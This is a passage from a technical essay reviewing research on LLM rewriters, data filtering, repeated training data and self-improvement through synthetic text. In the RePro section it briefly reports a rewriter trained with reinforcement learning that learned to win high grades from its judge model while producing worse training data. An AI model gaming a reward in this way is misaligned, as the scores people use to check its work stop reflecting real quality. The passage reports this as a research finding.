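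SmolLM2's text was more varied but much less accurate. Only 57 percent of its equations were correct, compared with 79 percent of Qwen's, and 23 percent of its supposed mathematics contained no digits. From a page about the Los Angeles architect Paul Revere Williams, it produced a "problem" asking who he was and a "solution" that gave a short biography.

Template collapse plausibly explains Qwen's low score, but it doesn't explain the ranking of the other families. Falcon 3 came second with only 476 different openings, while Gemma 3 had 1,857 and scored more than 0.8 points lower. Across the team's data, uniform formatting had a weak correlation with performance (−0.29). SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, and its lead came mainly from SQuAD v2. A rewriter that responds to a request for mathematics with questions about the passage may simply be preparing its successor for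 that test.

Developers train their models to follow instructions, but a rewriter that follows them more closely isn't necessarily more useful. This problem may be easy to fix, for example by rotating among many prompts. If so, it wouldn't limit future rewriters much.

### Where other studies find a plateau

DatologyAI also varied the size of the rewriter, using Llama models and a fixed prompt. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports that successors with 1 billion parameters averaged 47.3 percent on 14 benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8 with 3 billion and 49.2 with 8 billion, compared with 45.5 for the baseline without rewriting. Increasing the rewriter from 1 to 3 billion parameters added 1.5 points, but increasing it from 3 to 8 billion added only 0.4.

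In another experiment, the company used models from four families as rewriters and compared each model's own benchmark score with the score of the successor trained on its rewritten data. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest score of the four, 59.6 percent, but produced the best successor, which scored 49.9 percent. Phi-4 had the highest, 66.6 percent, and its successor scored 49.5 percent. Mistral-7B scored 66.0 percent and produced the worst successor, at 48.9 percent. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the successors differed by only a point, but a strong link between general ability and rewriting should have been visible when the rewriters' scores spanned seven points. DatologyAI warns that rewriter size may matter more with more sophisticated methods or harder benchmarks.

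Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained about 200 successors with 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Successors consistently had lower validation loss with the 8-billion-parameter rewriter than with the 3-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better for question-and-answer rewrites and consistently worse for Wikipedia-style prose. Rewritten text made up at most 20 percent of the mix, so no successor trained on more than about a billion tokens of it. The test is small, but it doesn't depend on question-and-answer benchmarks.

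The three studies put the plateau at roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used different model families, prompts and measures, so the exact figure isn't very meaningful. All three found that a small model is enough to restate a page, but that a rewriter can be too small.

According to Niklaus and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues take the opposite view, that successful rewriting needs a large model. Nguyen and colleagues' own results give this only limited support. Successors with 3 billion parameters scored 37.5 when trained on pages rewritten by ReWire's 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 36.8 when trained on Nemotron-CC's Wikipedia-style rewrites, made with a 12-billion-parameter model. The prompts and source pages also differ, so the size of the rewriter may not explain the difference in scores.

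On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ReWire's rewritten pages raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter successor from 32.6 to 44.7 percent, while doubling the supply of web pages raised it to only 35.6 percent. This result is more suggestive, but much of the gain from rewriting may also be distillation, since a large rewriter has learned many of the facts that MMLU tests.

None of these comparisons used a leading commercial model as the rewriter. The successors were small and were tested mostly on questions about common knowledge and short passages. A rewriter might well need to be far more capable to fill in the missing steps of a proof or notice that an argument on a web page is wrong. Such rewriting would help most on reasoning tests that these successors could barely attempt. The steady rise in GSM8K scores is the only sign here that a more capable rewriter helps with reasoning.

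### Training a small model to rewrite

A small rewriter can also improve by training for the job. *RePro* does this with reinforcement learning, starting from either OLMo2-1B or Qwen3-4B. The rewriter earns a reward for each page:

reward = 3 × (grade of the rewrite − grade of the original) + M + S + L

The grade comes from DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges text on 13 criteria, such as coherence and topic focus, and gives an overall mark of up to 5. M, S and L are each 1 if the rewrite passes a check and 0 if it fails. M is 1 if an automatic comparison finds that the meaning has stayed close to the original. S is 1 if the structure is the same, for example if a page with headings keeps them. L is 1 if the rewrite is no more than 1.25 times as long as the original. A rewrite that raises a page from 3 to 5 earns 9 points if it passes all three checks, but 6 if it adds padding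 and invented material and fails them all.

Training used 41,000 pages. The model wrote eight versions of each page, and training made versions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers compared the results with ReWire's text. The scores below use DCLM's scale. Each successor that used rewritten text trained on equal amounts of original and rewritten tokens.

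| Successor | Web pages only | 70-billion rewriter, prompted | 1-billion rewriter, trained | 4-billion rewriter, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.3 |

The trained rewriters produced at least twice the gain of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the smaller rewriter did about as well as the larger. ReWire may have had a small advantage, since its text came from a larger pool of pages. The study did not train a 70-billion-parameter model, so we can infer little from the comparison about how one would do with the same training.

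Further tests with the smallest successor show that the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B scored 19.8 with a prompt and no special training. When it learned from 50,000 rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead, it scored 19.2, or 20.3 with a prompt that described the aims of the reward. Adding reinforcement learning after the GPT-4o examples gave 20.8, still below the 21.7 from reinforcement learning alone. The paper treats this as evidence that even GPT-4o is a poor rewriter unless trained for the task. But the experiment tested a small model imitating GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's own rewrites might have done better.

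The checks on meaning, structure and length were essential. Without them, the rewriter quickly learned to get high grades from DataMan, but a successor trained on its text scored 19.5. A rewriter trained to get high grades from a judge can therefore produce worse training data even as its grades rise.

These results suggest that data quality depends less on a model's general ability than expected. A developer can get better data by training a small model with a suitable reward, without needing a better general model. A new generation of general models would then improve the data further only if it provided a better reward or a better starting point. In this case, starting from a stronger model made almost no difference.

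### Do stronger judges make better filters?

For filtering, there is less evidence from text, but it weakly favors more capable models. Llama-3.3-70B did better on average than two smaller judges on German web text, but using a judge well can also matter a lot, for example by having it compare pages in pairs.

A stronger judge's advantage may also be lost when a small classifier has to reproduce its grades. Even if a better judge could recognise a subtle error in an argument, a classifier that relies mainly on topic and style would probably miss it.

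Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) tested the question more directly with images in *Data Filtering Networks*. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. A CLIP model turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Developers can use it to recognise objects in pictures, or to filter a web collection of captioned pictures by dropping pairs with low similarity.

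Fang and colleagues had CLIP models of varying ability each filter the same 128 million pairs, then trained a new model on each selection. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, did not predict how well it filtered. One model with 30 percent lower accuracy than OpenAI's filtered just as well. The team had raised the possibility that models could repeatedly filter data to train better successors, but wrote that "this does not seem to be true".

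The quality of the filter's own training data mattered far more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs, starting with a carefully selected collection and replacing more and more of it with unfiltered web data. The filters' accuracy on ImageNet declined gradually, but even a small share of unfiltered data made them only slightly better than no filter.

Their best filter was one of the smallest standard CLIP designs, trained on 357 million pairs with captions that people had checked. The dataset it selected helped train a much larger model that reached 84.4 percent on ImageNet. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute needed for the final model. Making the filter larger helped little, but longer training and further training on selected examples helped more.

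*Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023), a separate entry in a data-filtering competition, supports both findings. It found no correlation between how well models did on ordinary tasks and how well they filtered data, contrary to its initial expectation. A model given extra training on a small, clean set of captioned images did filter better.

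Matching a caption to a picture is a much narrower task than judging an explanation of calculus, so these results may not carry over to text. They do show that a model can be better at a test without being better at choosing training data. In both image studies, the better filters were trained on cleaner examples, and in the larger study people had checked those examples.

### What a larger rewriter costs

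A rewriter uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 1 trillion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 × 10²³ with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training an 8-billion-parameter successor on those tokens once takes 4.8 × 10²². The small rewriter therefore adds 7 percent to the training compute, while the large one uses almost three times as much compute as training. Reading the source pages roughly doubles both rewriting figures if the pages and their rewrites are about the same length.

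Even without counting the compute used to read the source text, a developer who uses the rewritten text once would need it to make training 3.9 times as efficient to make up for the compute spent on the 70-billion-parameter rewriter. With the small rewriter, training would need to be only 7 percent more efficient.

Actual running times show a similar gap. Niklaus and colleagues chose SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters for FinePhrase and generated its 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 hours. ReWire's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours. At the two dollars an hour assumed earlier for FineWeb-Edu, FinePhrase would have cost about $29,000 and ReWire about $700,000. In the FinePhrase team's tests, the table version of FinePhrase also scored higher than ReWire's released text, 17.18 to 13.49.

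Generating text with the 70-billion-parameter rewriter would add only about 6 percent to the compute needed to train a 405-billion-parameter successor, or 12 percent if the rewriter's reading of the original text is included. A leading developer could accept that for even a modest improvement in the data. But the largest successor in any of these comparisons of rewriter size had 6.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, so the comparisons provide little evidence about whether the improvement would appear at 405 billion parameters.

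## Does filtering still help when compute is plentiful and data is scarce?

The filtering experiments described so far had more text available than they needed for training. A developer with much more compute has to choose between training on a small, good corpus many times and adding worse pages the model has not seen.

DCLM's filtered corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens. The largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would be about four passes over that corpus. A future model trained on 100 trillion tokens would need about 26 passes.

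### What repeated text is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure the effect of repeating data. Up to about four passes, repeated text worked almost as well as new text. Their largest model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Further passes helped less, and beyond about 16 they added little.

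They fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. D′ can't exceed about 16 times U, however long training lasts.

Training on 100 trillion tokens drawn from 3.8 trillion unique ones means repeating the data 25.3 times after the first pass (R). This is equivalent to training on about 50 trillion unique tokens (D′), so about half of the training compute is wasted. The last pass is worth less than a fifth of a pass over new text, and no amount of further repetition can raise D′ above 61 trillion.

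Suppose a filtered token is worth two tokens from a looser corpus ten times as large (the factor of two is invented). By the same formula, a model trained on 15 trillion filtered tokens would need 1.9 times as many from the looser corpus to do equally well. This compute multiplier falls to 1.4 at 50 trillion filtered tokens and 1.04 at 100 trillion. Beyond that, filtering does harm because the model has less and less left to learn from the same pages.

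This formula lets returns fall to zero but never below, whereas real models can get worse with repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that the damage grew faster than the number of repeats and was worse for larger models. Their simplest correction treats repeated tokens as new in the usual loss formula and then adds a penalty:

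P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. In one test, the budget was 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best choice under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula was seven passes with a model of 950 million parameters, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The best choice under the new law was three passes with 2.2 billion parameters, which reached 17.7.

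That larger model had more than four parameters per unique token. A model with a trillion parameters trained on DCLM's corpus would have about a quarter of a parameter per token, so each repeat would do much less harm if the simple penalty holds at that scale. Developers can also reduce the harm by raising weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. A tenfold increase in weight decay cut the fitted penalty by about 70 percent.

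### Looser filters for longer runs

The claim that the right filter depends on compute comes from research on images. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) attributed the harm from aggressive filtering to repeated training on the same data. Gao (2021) had earlier found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, that aggressive filtering could make a language model worse, but he suspected the cause was over-optimizing an imperfect quality score.

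One experiment compared a CLIP model trained on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with one trained only on the tenth that LAION, a popular filter, rated best. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on the full pool scored higher. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, while the other had seen each pair three or four times.

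Goyal and colleagues then sorted the pool by quality and measured how quickly each part lost its value. They modelled the error after n examples as

y = a × n^b + d

where a more negative b means more useful data. With each repeat, b shrinks towards zero, halving after a fixed number of repeats. It started at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After about four passes, the best pairs were less useful than the worse ones were on first sight. On ImageNet, the object-recognition test, the law recommended keeping the top 10 percent for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20 percent for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent after that.

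The same shift occurs with text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ranked web pages with DCLM's classifier and mixed a limited supply of top pages with an unlimited supply of ordinary ones. The top 5 percent worked best until about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10 percent overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent. The looser threshold did better even though the test text was the filter's own standard of quality, the set of good examples used to train the classifier.

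Mixing also made repetition less harmful. Across more than 2,000 runs, the best number of passes over the scarce text rose to between 15 and 20, because the ordinary text kept adding new material. These models had at most 805 million parameters, and larger ones did best with fewer repeats.

### When repeating better text wins

Repeating filtered text many times can still work better than training once on a larger corpus. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered by rules, with DCLM's corpus, which is roughly the best tenth of RefinedWeb as chosen by a classifier. With the same number of training tokens, ten passes over the DCLM text beat one pass over RefinedWeb at every compute budget tested.

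This result depended on weight decay. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 55.0 on DCLM's scale after one pass over 252 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained for ten passes over a tenth as much text scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with double that.

The compute budget in the comparison allowed only one pass over RefinedWeb. A developer with ten times as much compute could train on RefinedWeb for ten passes, but would need a hundred passes over the DCLM text to use the same amount. Fang and colleagues expect that RefinedWeb, which is less strictly filtered, would then produce the better model.

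Counting passes can also understate repetition, because a corpus may already contain many near-copies of the same page. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33 percent of a DCLM corpus built from part of the crawl, and 83 percent of one built from 20 times as many crawl files. In the larger corpus, each distinct page appears about six times on average, so 26 passes would show it to the model about 150 times.

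A quality score can also determine how often to repeat each page. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) ranked a cleaned web corpus by the average of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scores, then fitted a law that predicts loss from page quality and the number of repeats. Too much repetition hurt performance. For example, of two 850-million-parameter models that started out level, the one that saw the top 5 percent about 16 times finished worse than the one that saw it about 10 times.

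With about enough compute to train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus once, the law's best recipe drew half the training tokens from the top 5 percent of pages and nearly all the rest from the next 15 percent. The model therefore trained on the best pages about ten times, the next best about three times, and almost none of the remaining four-fifths. This recipe beat the four others the team tried.

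Many developers have more text than they can train on. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained largely on English and Korean text, describes a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than the project could use. The team selected the text it expected to be most efficient for training and saved the most valuable and difficult of it for the later stages. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained for four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same data are nearly as good as training on new data.

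### Unfiltered Common Crawl

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers short of data to keep filtering noisy text, and their main experiments used C4, which is already cleaned. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether even raw Common Crawl needs filtering if compute is unlimited.

They couldn't train on the whole crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from it and filtered each pool, which preserved the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered sets. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters for increasing numbers of passes over the data, tuning weight decay, and compared the lowest loss they reached with each dataset. They tried five filters on the smallest pool.

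| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of pool left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Those a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all three filters above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
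| DCLM | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and score highly for quality | 2.1% | 14 million |

As compute increased, unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on text from the first four filters. With 330 million or more, models trained on unfiltered text beat those trained on text from any of the five filters after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss, 3.37.

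Mohri and colleagues averaged loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, none of which is raw web text, so the test was not biased towards raw web text. Training on unfiltered text still gave the lowest loss on each of the three. Loss may understate the benefit of filtering, since Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filters could improve benchmark accuracy while making loss worse. Mohri and colleagues also ran three easy benchmarks, which gave noisier results but roughly the same trends.

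A more serious objection is that 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters. The team therefore tested 100 million DCLM-filtered tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, against the same unfiltered pool. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This makes the small-scale result fairly convincing, although a billion-parameter model still has ten parameters for every token.

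### Adding junk

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of text that were much worse than ordinary web pages. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words such as "xkk" and "hqovl". The other was web pages from outside the pool with their words shuffled.

Adding either shuffled pages or random strings to the pool hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, however, models trained on the pool plus shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model given the most shuffled text, eight times the size of the pool, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Random strings did not help consistently, but they did less harm to larger models.

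The shuffled pages probably helped because they still contained information. Mohri and colleagues point out that "The capital of France is Paris" links France with Paris even if the words are out of order. After 11 billion tokens, a model trained only on the pool had seen it about 16 times, so even shuffled new pages could be as useful as another repeat. The benefit disappeared when the team measured loss only on the first token of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the rest is shuffled.

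They suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear model that learns several tasks with completely separate inputs. The extra tasks do no harm if the model has enough capacity for all of them, but otherwise the tasks compete for it. A transformer is far more complicated, so the proof illustrates the explanation but doesn't establish it.

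### The projection to 10³⁰ operations

Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on pools of different sizes to estimate when filtering would stop helping in a real training run. For each pool and model size, they looked for the crossing point, the number of training tokens at which unfiltered text beats the best loss the same model can reach on RefinedWeb.

At 1 billion parameters, models trained on unfiltered text caught up with those trained on filtered text after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger thus needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while at 80 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text never caught up on the largest pool.

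The team then made two alternative assumptions about how model size would grow with the data: 600 training tokens per parameter, following the DeepSeek V4 model, or four passes over the pool. Under each assumption, they calculated the compute at the crossing point for several model sizes, fitted a power law and extended it to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text collected for DataComp-LM. Both extrapolations put the crossing point at about 10³⁰ operations, which is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest current runs and ten times the 10²⁹ they cite as a forecast for 2030.

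Under the compute rule, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations at 600 tokens per parameter would have 17 trillion parameters and make about 42 passes over the entire crawl. With only four passes, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. The two estimates have the same compute but a tenfold difference in model size, and both depend on the same small experiments.

The projection extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl, and the longest runs took two or three days on eight H200 chips. At the H100 rate used earlier, that is under 10²¹ operations, a billionth of the projected figure. The fits are very close, but each has at most five points because the study used only five model sizes. Some of the crossing points are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped too early. The true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or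 lower.

The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, whose filtering rules do not use a model to judge quality. A strict quality classifier leaves less text, so unfiltered text might overtake the classifier's selection at a lower compute budget. But a developer could loosen the classifier's threshold long before abandoning it, and Mohri and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test giving better pages more weight while keeping the rest, an approach that did well in the other studies.

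Mohri and colleagues list further omissions. They trained only dense models, and mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to bad data. They did not save the best text for the end of training, as many developers do, or include any later training stage. Rewriting might extend the supply of good text and raise the crossing point. Small random samples also contain fewer near-copies than the full crawl, and a crawl from before 2023 contains little AI-written text. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the limit.

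### What a better judge could still contribute

A filter's compute multiplier therefore depends on how long the model trains on the filtered data. If a developer measures a multiplier of two in a short run, most of that gain may be gone in a run a hundred times longer on the same pages. The filter's ranking of pages stays useful for longer than any particular threshold, because it can also guide which pages to add next and which to repeat.

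False statements may be the most harmful text for very large models, since these models can learn despite clutter. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, check them against the correct answers. For the average astronomy question, 2.0 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In all four subjects, supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones.

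A simple formula, which follows from one of their proofs, shows how much a filter could then add:

p′ = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the relevant text that is correct before filtering, and p′ is the share afterwards. The filter keeps a fraction t of the correct text and f of the incorrect text. If p is 90 percent and the filter keeps 10 percent of the correct text and 5 percent of the incorrect text, p′ is about 95 percent. If it keeps 10 percent of both, it removes nine-tenths of the text and p′ is still 90 percent.

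A classifier that responds mainly to topic and style may do little better than that second case. A filter that could recognise well-written falsehoods might still be useful when there is enough compute to make simpler filters unnecessary, but none of these experiments tested one.

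## Can rewriting help without a stronger teacher?

Some of the gains from rewriting may come from distillation, which can't help a developer that already has the best model. Rewriting can help that developer only if a model can improve its successor by restating text that both train on.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem in information theory appears to rule this out. Let W stand for some facts about the world, X for a corpus, and Y for any text that a procedure makes from X alone, with or without random choices. Then

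I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing a text therefore can't make it more informative about the world.

In the invented baking passage, the blogger kept a sourdough starter at 16 °C and waited nine days. A model trained on a corpus that includes this page can rewrite it in many ways, but rewriting won't reveal how long the starter would have taken at 25 °C. If the model gives a figure, it comes from other pages in the corpus or is a guess. A rewriter trained on a larger corpus may be able to supply the answer, but that is distillation. On this view, rewriting stops helping when no stronger teacher exists.

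The theorem is correct about how much information a text can contain, but it doesn't limit how much of that information a learner can extract. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take more computation than anyone has, so a text that lists the primes can be far more useful than one that gives only their product. Language models have a similar problem with much simpler inferences. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" failed to infer that B is A. The model learns something when the reversed sentence is added to the corpus, even though the sentence adds no information.

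Developers of image-recognition systems routinely train on altered copies of pictures, a practice called data augmentation. A blurred copy of a dog photograph adds no information about the dog, but training on it teaches the network to recognize dogs in blurred pictures. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such alterations help at almost every size of model and dataset. Developers who blur pictures already know that blurring doesn't change the subject. Rewriting similarly requires knowing that two wordings mean the same thing, and a model can learn this from the corpus itself.

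### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much a learner with limited computation can get from data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the structure that the learner can find, and the second is what still looks random to it. Random digits have almost no epiplexity because they contain nothing to learn, and a phrase repeated a million times also has almost none because a very short program describes it. To estimate epiplexity roughly, researchers can train a neural network on the data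 and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

Finzi and colleagues generated data from rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. A simple rule updates each cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the result. With one rule, the model learned the pattern almost at once. With another, it made no progress, because the output looked random. With a third, the loss kept falling slowly as the model used more compute, a sign that it was finding more structure. The programs for the three rules are almost identical and take the same compute to run, so the same amount of computation can create learnable structure, noise or monotony. Rewriting carries the same risk, and Qwen 3's repetitive word problems were probably closer to monotony.

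A second experiment changed only the order of the data. Each example contained the moves of a chess game and the final position. A model that sees the moves first can easily work out the position, but one that sees the position first has to reconstruct the moves. Models that saw the position first had a higher loss but, by this measure, learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they were as good at chess puzzles as the other models and better at judging which side was ahead.

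This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that rewriting web pages works. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues also applied the measure to the usual formula for loss and found that the size of the dataset limits how much structure a learner can extract, however much compute it has.

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without outside data, using only the rules and games against itself. The rules of chess determine who won each game, but a rewriter has no comparable way to check whether its version of a page is true. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt to pretrain without human text, in which one part of the system searches for computer programs whose output is useful training data for the other part. Such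 training might teach a model to find patterns, but it could not teach it facts about the world, such as the capital of France.

### A model that trains on its own rewrites

The simplest way to exclude a stronger teacher is to use the same model as rewriter and student. *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model rewrote the articles from QuALITY, a reading test, hundreds of times in the four WRAP styles. The articles total only 1.3 million tokens, and the model trained on the rewrites for 840 million. Its accuracy on questions about the articles, answered from memory, rose by 16.6 percent. Training on the original articles for up to as many tokens raised it by at most 3.5 percent.

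The model already had all the knowledge it used to write those versions, so distillation from a stronger model can't explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from practice with questions and answers, which were one of the four styles. But the gain kept growing after hundreds of rewrites of each article, by roughly the same amount each time the number of rewrites doubled.

Rewriting helped much less with other material. The team had the model rewrite *Gray's Anatomy*, a medical textbook, and tested it on the anatomy questions in MMLU. Training on the rewrites raised the score by at most 3.0 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the original text. Letting the model look up passages while answering raised it by 12.6 percent, so the book clearly contained more that could help. In earlier work, looking up passages raised the QuALITY score by 21.9 percent. Training on rewrites achieved about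 three-quarters of the gain from looking things up on QuALITY, but only about a quarter in anatomy. Kotha and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote the QuALITY questions about those particular articles, whereas the anatomy questions probably didn't come from the textbook. If so, the anatomy result is the better guide to pretraining, since developers can't know in advance what users will ask.

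Kotha and colleagues also tried to improve the rewriter. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter rewriter with the 8-billion-parameter one improved the 8-billion-parameter student by 3.8 percent, but moving to a 70-billion-parameter rewriter added only 1.2 percent. Training the rewriter on the articles first, to teach it the subject, made no difference. These results led them to doubt that a model could improve itself repeatedly by rewriting.

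The source page also seems to matter. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) tested models trained on about 5 million tokens of text they had generated without a source page or prompt. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters temporarily improved at reasoning, mathematics and code. Another model improved only on comprehension tests, often by no more than it did with ordinary text.

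### Learning how documents relate

Llama 3.1 had been trained on trillions of tokens before it rewrote the QuALITY articles, so that experiment shows how a capable model can absorb new documents, but not whether a model can get more out of its original training corpus. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining addresses that question directly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also describes the method, explains that it rules out distillation because a more capable teacher would make improvement trivial.

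Yang and colleagues start with an ordinary pretrained model and a fixed corpus. They use an embedding model to find pairs of documents with similar content, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They then train the pretrained model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Next, they give it documents from the corpus and have it write a related document for each, without telling it what kind to write. Finally, they train a new model from scratch on the original and generated text together.

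The researchers compared the result with two alternatives that used the same number of training tokens. One repeated the original corpus 20 times, and the other had access to much more human-written text. The scores are averages over six question-answering tests.

| Model size | Original corpus | Training tokens | Repeated text | With generated text | Much more human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
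| 3 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 3 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| 6 billion | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

By the paper's calculation, generated text gave 42, 48 and 58 percent of the gain from more human text. The paper describes the larger set of human text as having 20 times more unique data, which is accurate for the smallest run. In the trillion-token runs, that set had 482 billion unique tokens, or about ten times as many, and training went through them about twice. A smaller test suggested that training on text twice instead of once makes almost no difference.

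The gains in the longer runs are small, and the individual scores look noisy. With the 6-billion-parameter model, generated text improved the harder half of ARC by 0.8 points, while the extra human text improved it by only 0.2. The results are also weaker when measured by how well the models predict text. On one collection of web text, generated text achieved about half of the possible reduction in perplexity in the smallest run, but only about a sixth and two-sevenths in the longer runs. In several earlier experiments, rewritten text also helped more on benchmarks than on loss.

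The generated documents stray much further from their sources than rewrites do. In one source, a forum thread about San Diego coffee houses, a contributor complained that Café Lestat had good beans but average baristas. The model used the thread to write a promotional article that called the café's baristas amazing. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of documents from the smallest run, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents.

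Yang and colleagues suggest why such text could still be useful. Suppose two related documents, d₁ and d₂, express the same underlying concept c, and are otherwise independent. Then

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. To predict the second document, the model has to infer what the first is about, and the generated text passes on what it learned by doing so. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated and never requires this. The researchers don't claim that the corpus gains information. They attribute the improvement to the transformer's "poor inductive bias", meaning that a better design might notice these relationships by itself. With such a design, the benefit of generating the text would disappear.

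The method does use some outside help. A small Qwen model found the pairs of related documents, although it only had to judge whether two documents were similar. The comparison also leaves out the compute for training the first model and generating text with it. Even so, this is the best evidence that a model can improve its successor's pretraining without a stronger teacher, because no outside model wrote any of the added text.

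### Many versions of each page

Kim and colleagues measured how much rewriting helps when the supply of human text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They trained models of 300 million parameters on 164,000 web pages containing 200 million tokens. Training on the pages alone, with the number of passes and the weight decay carefully tuned, gave a loss of 3.55 on other pages from the same corpus. They then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Adding these versions lowered the loss to 3.41, where it seemed to level off.

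To convert this into data efficiency, the team used a curve from earlier work that relates loss to the amount of human text:

L(D) = 1.30 / D^0.23 + 1.89

Solving for D at each loss and dividing one result by the other gives

((3.55 − 1.89) / (3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

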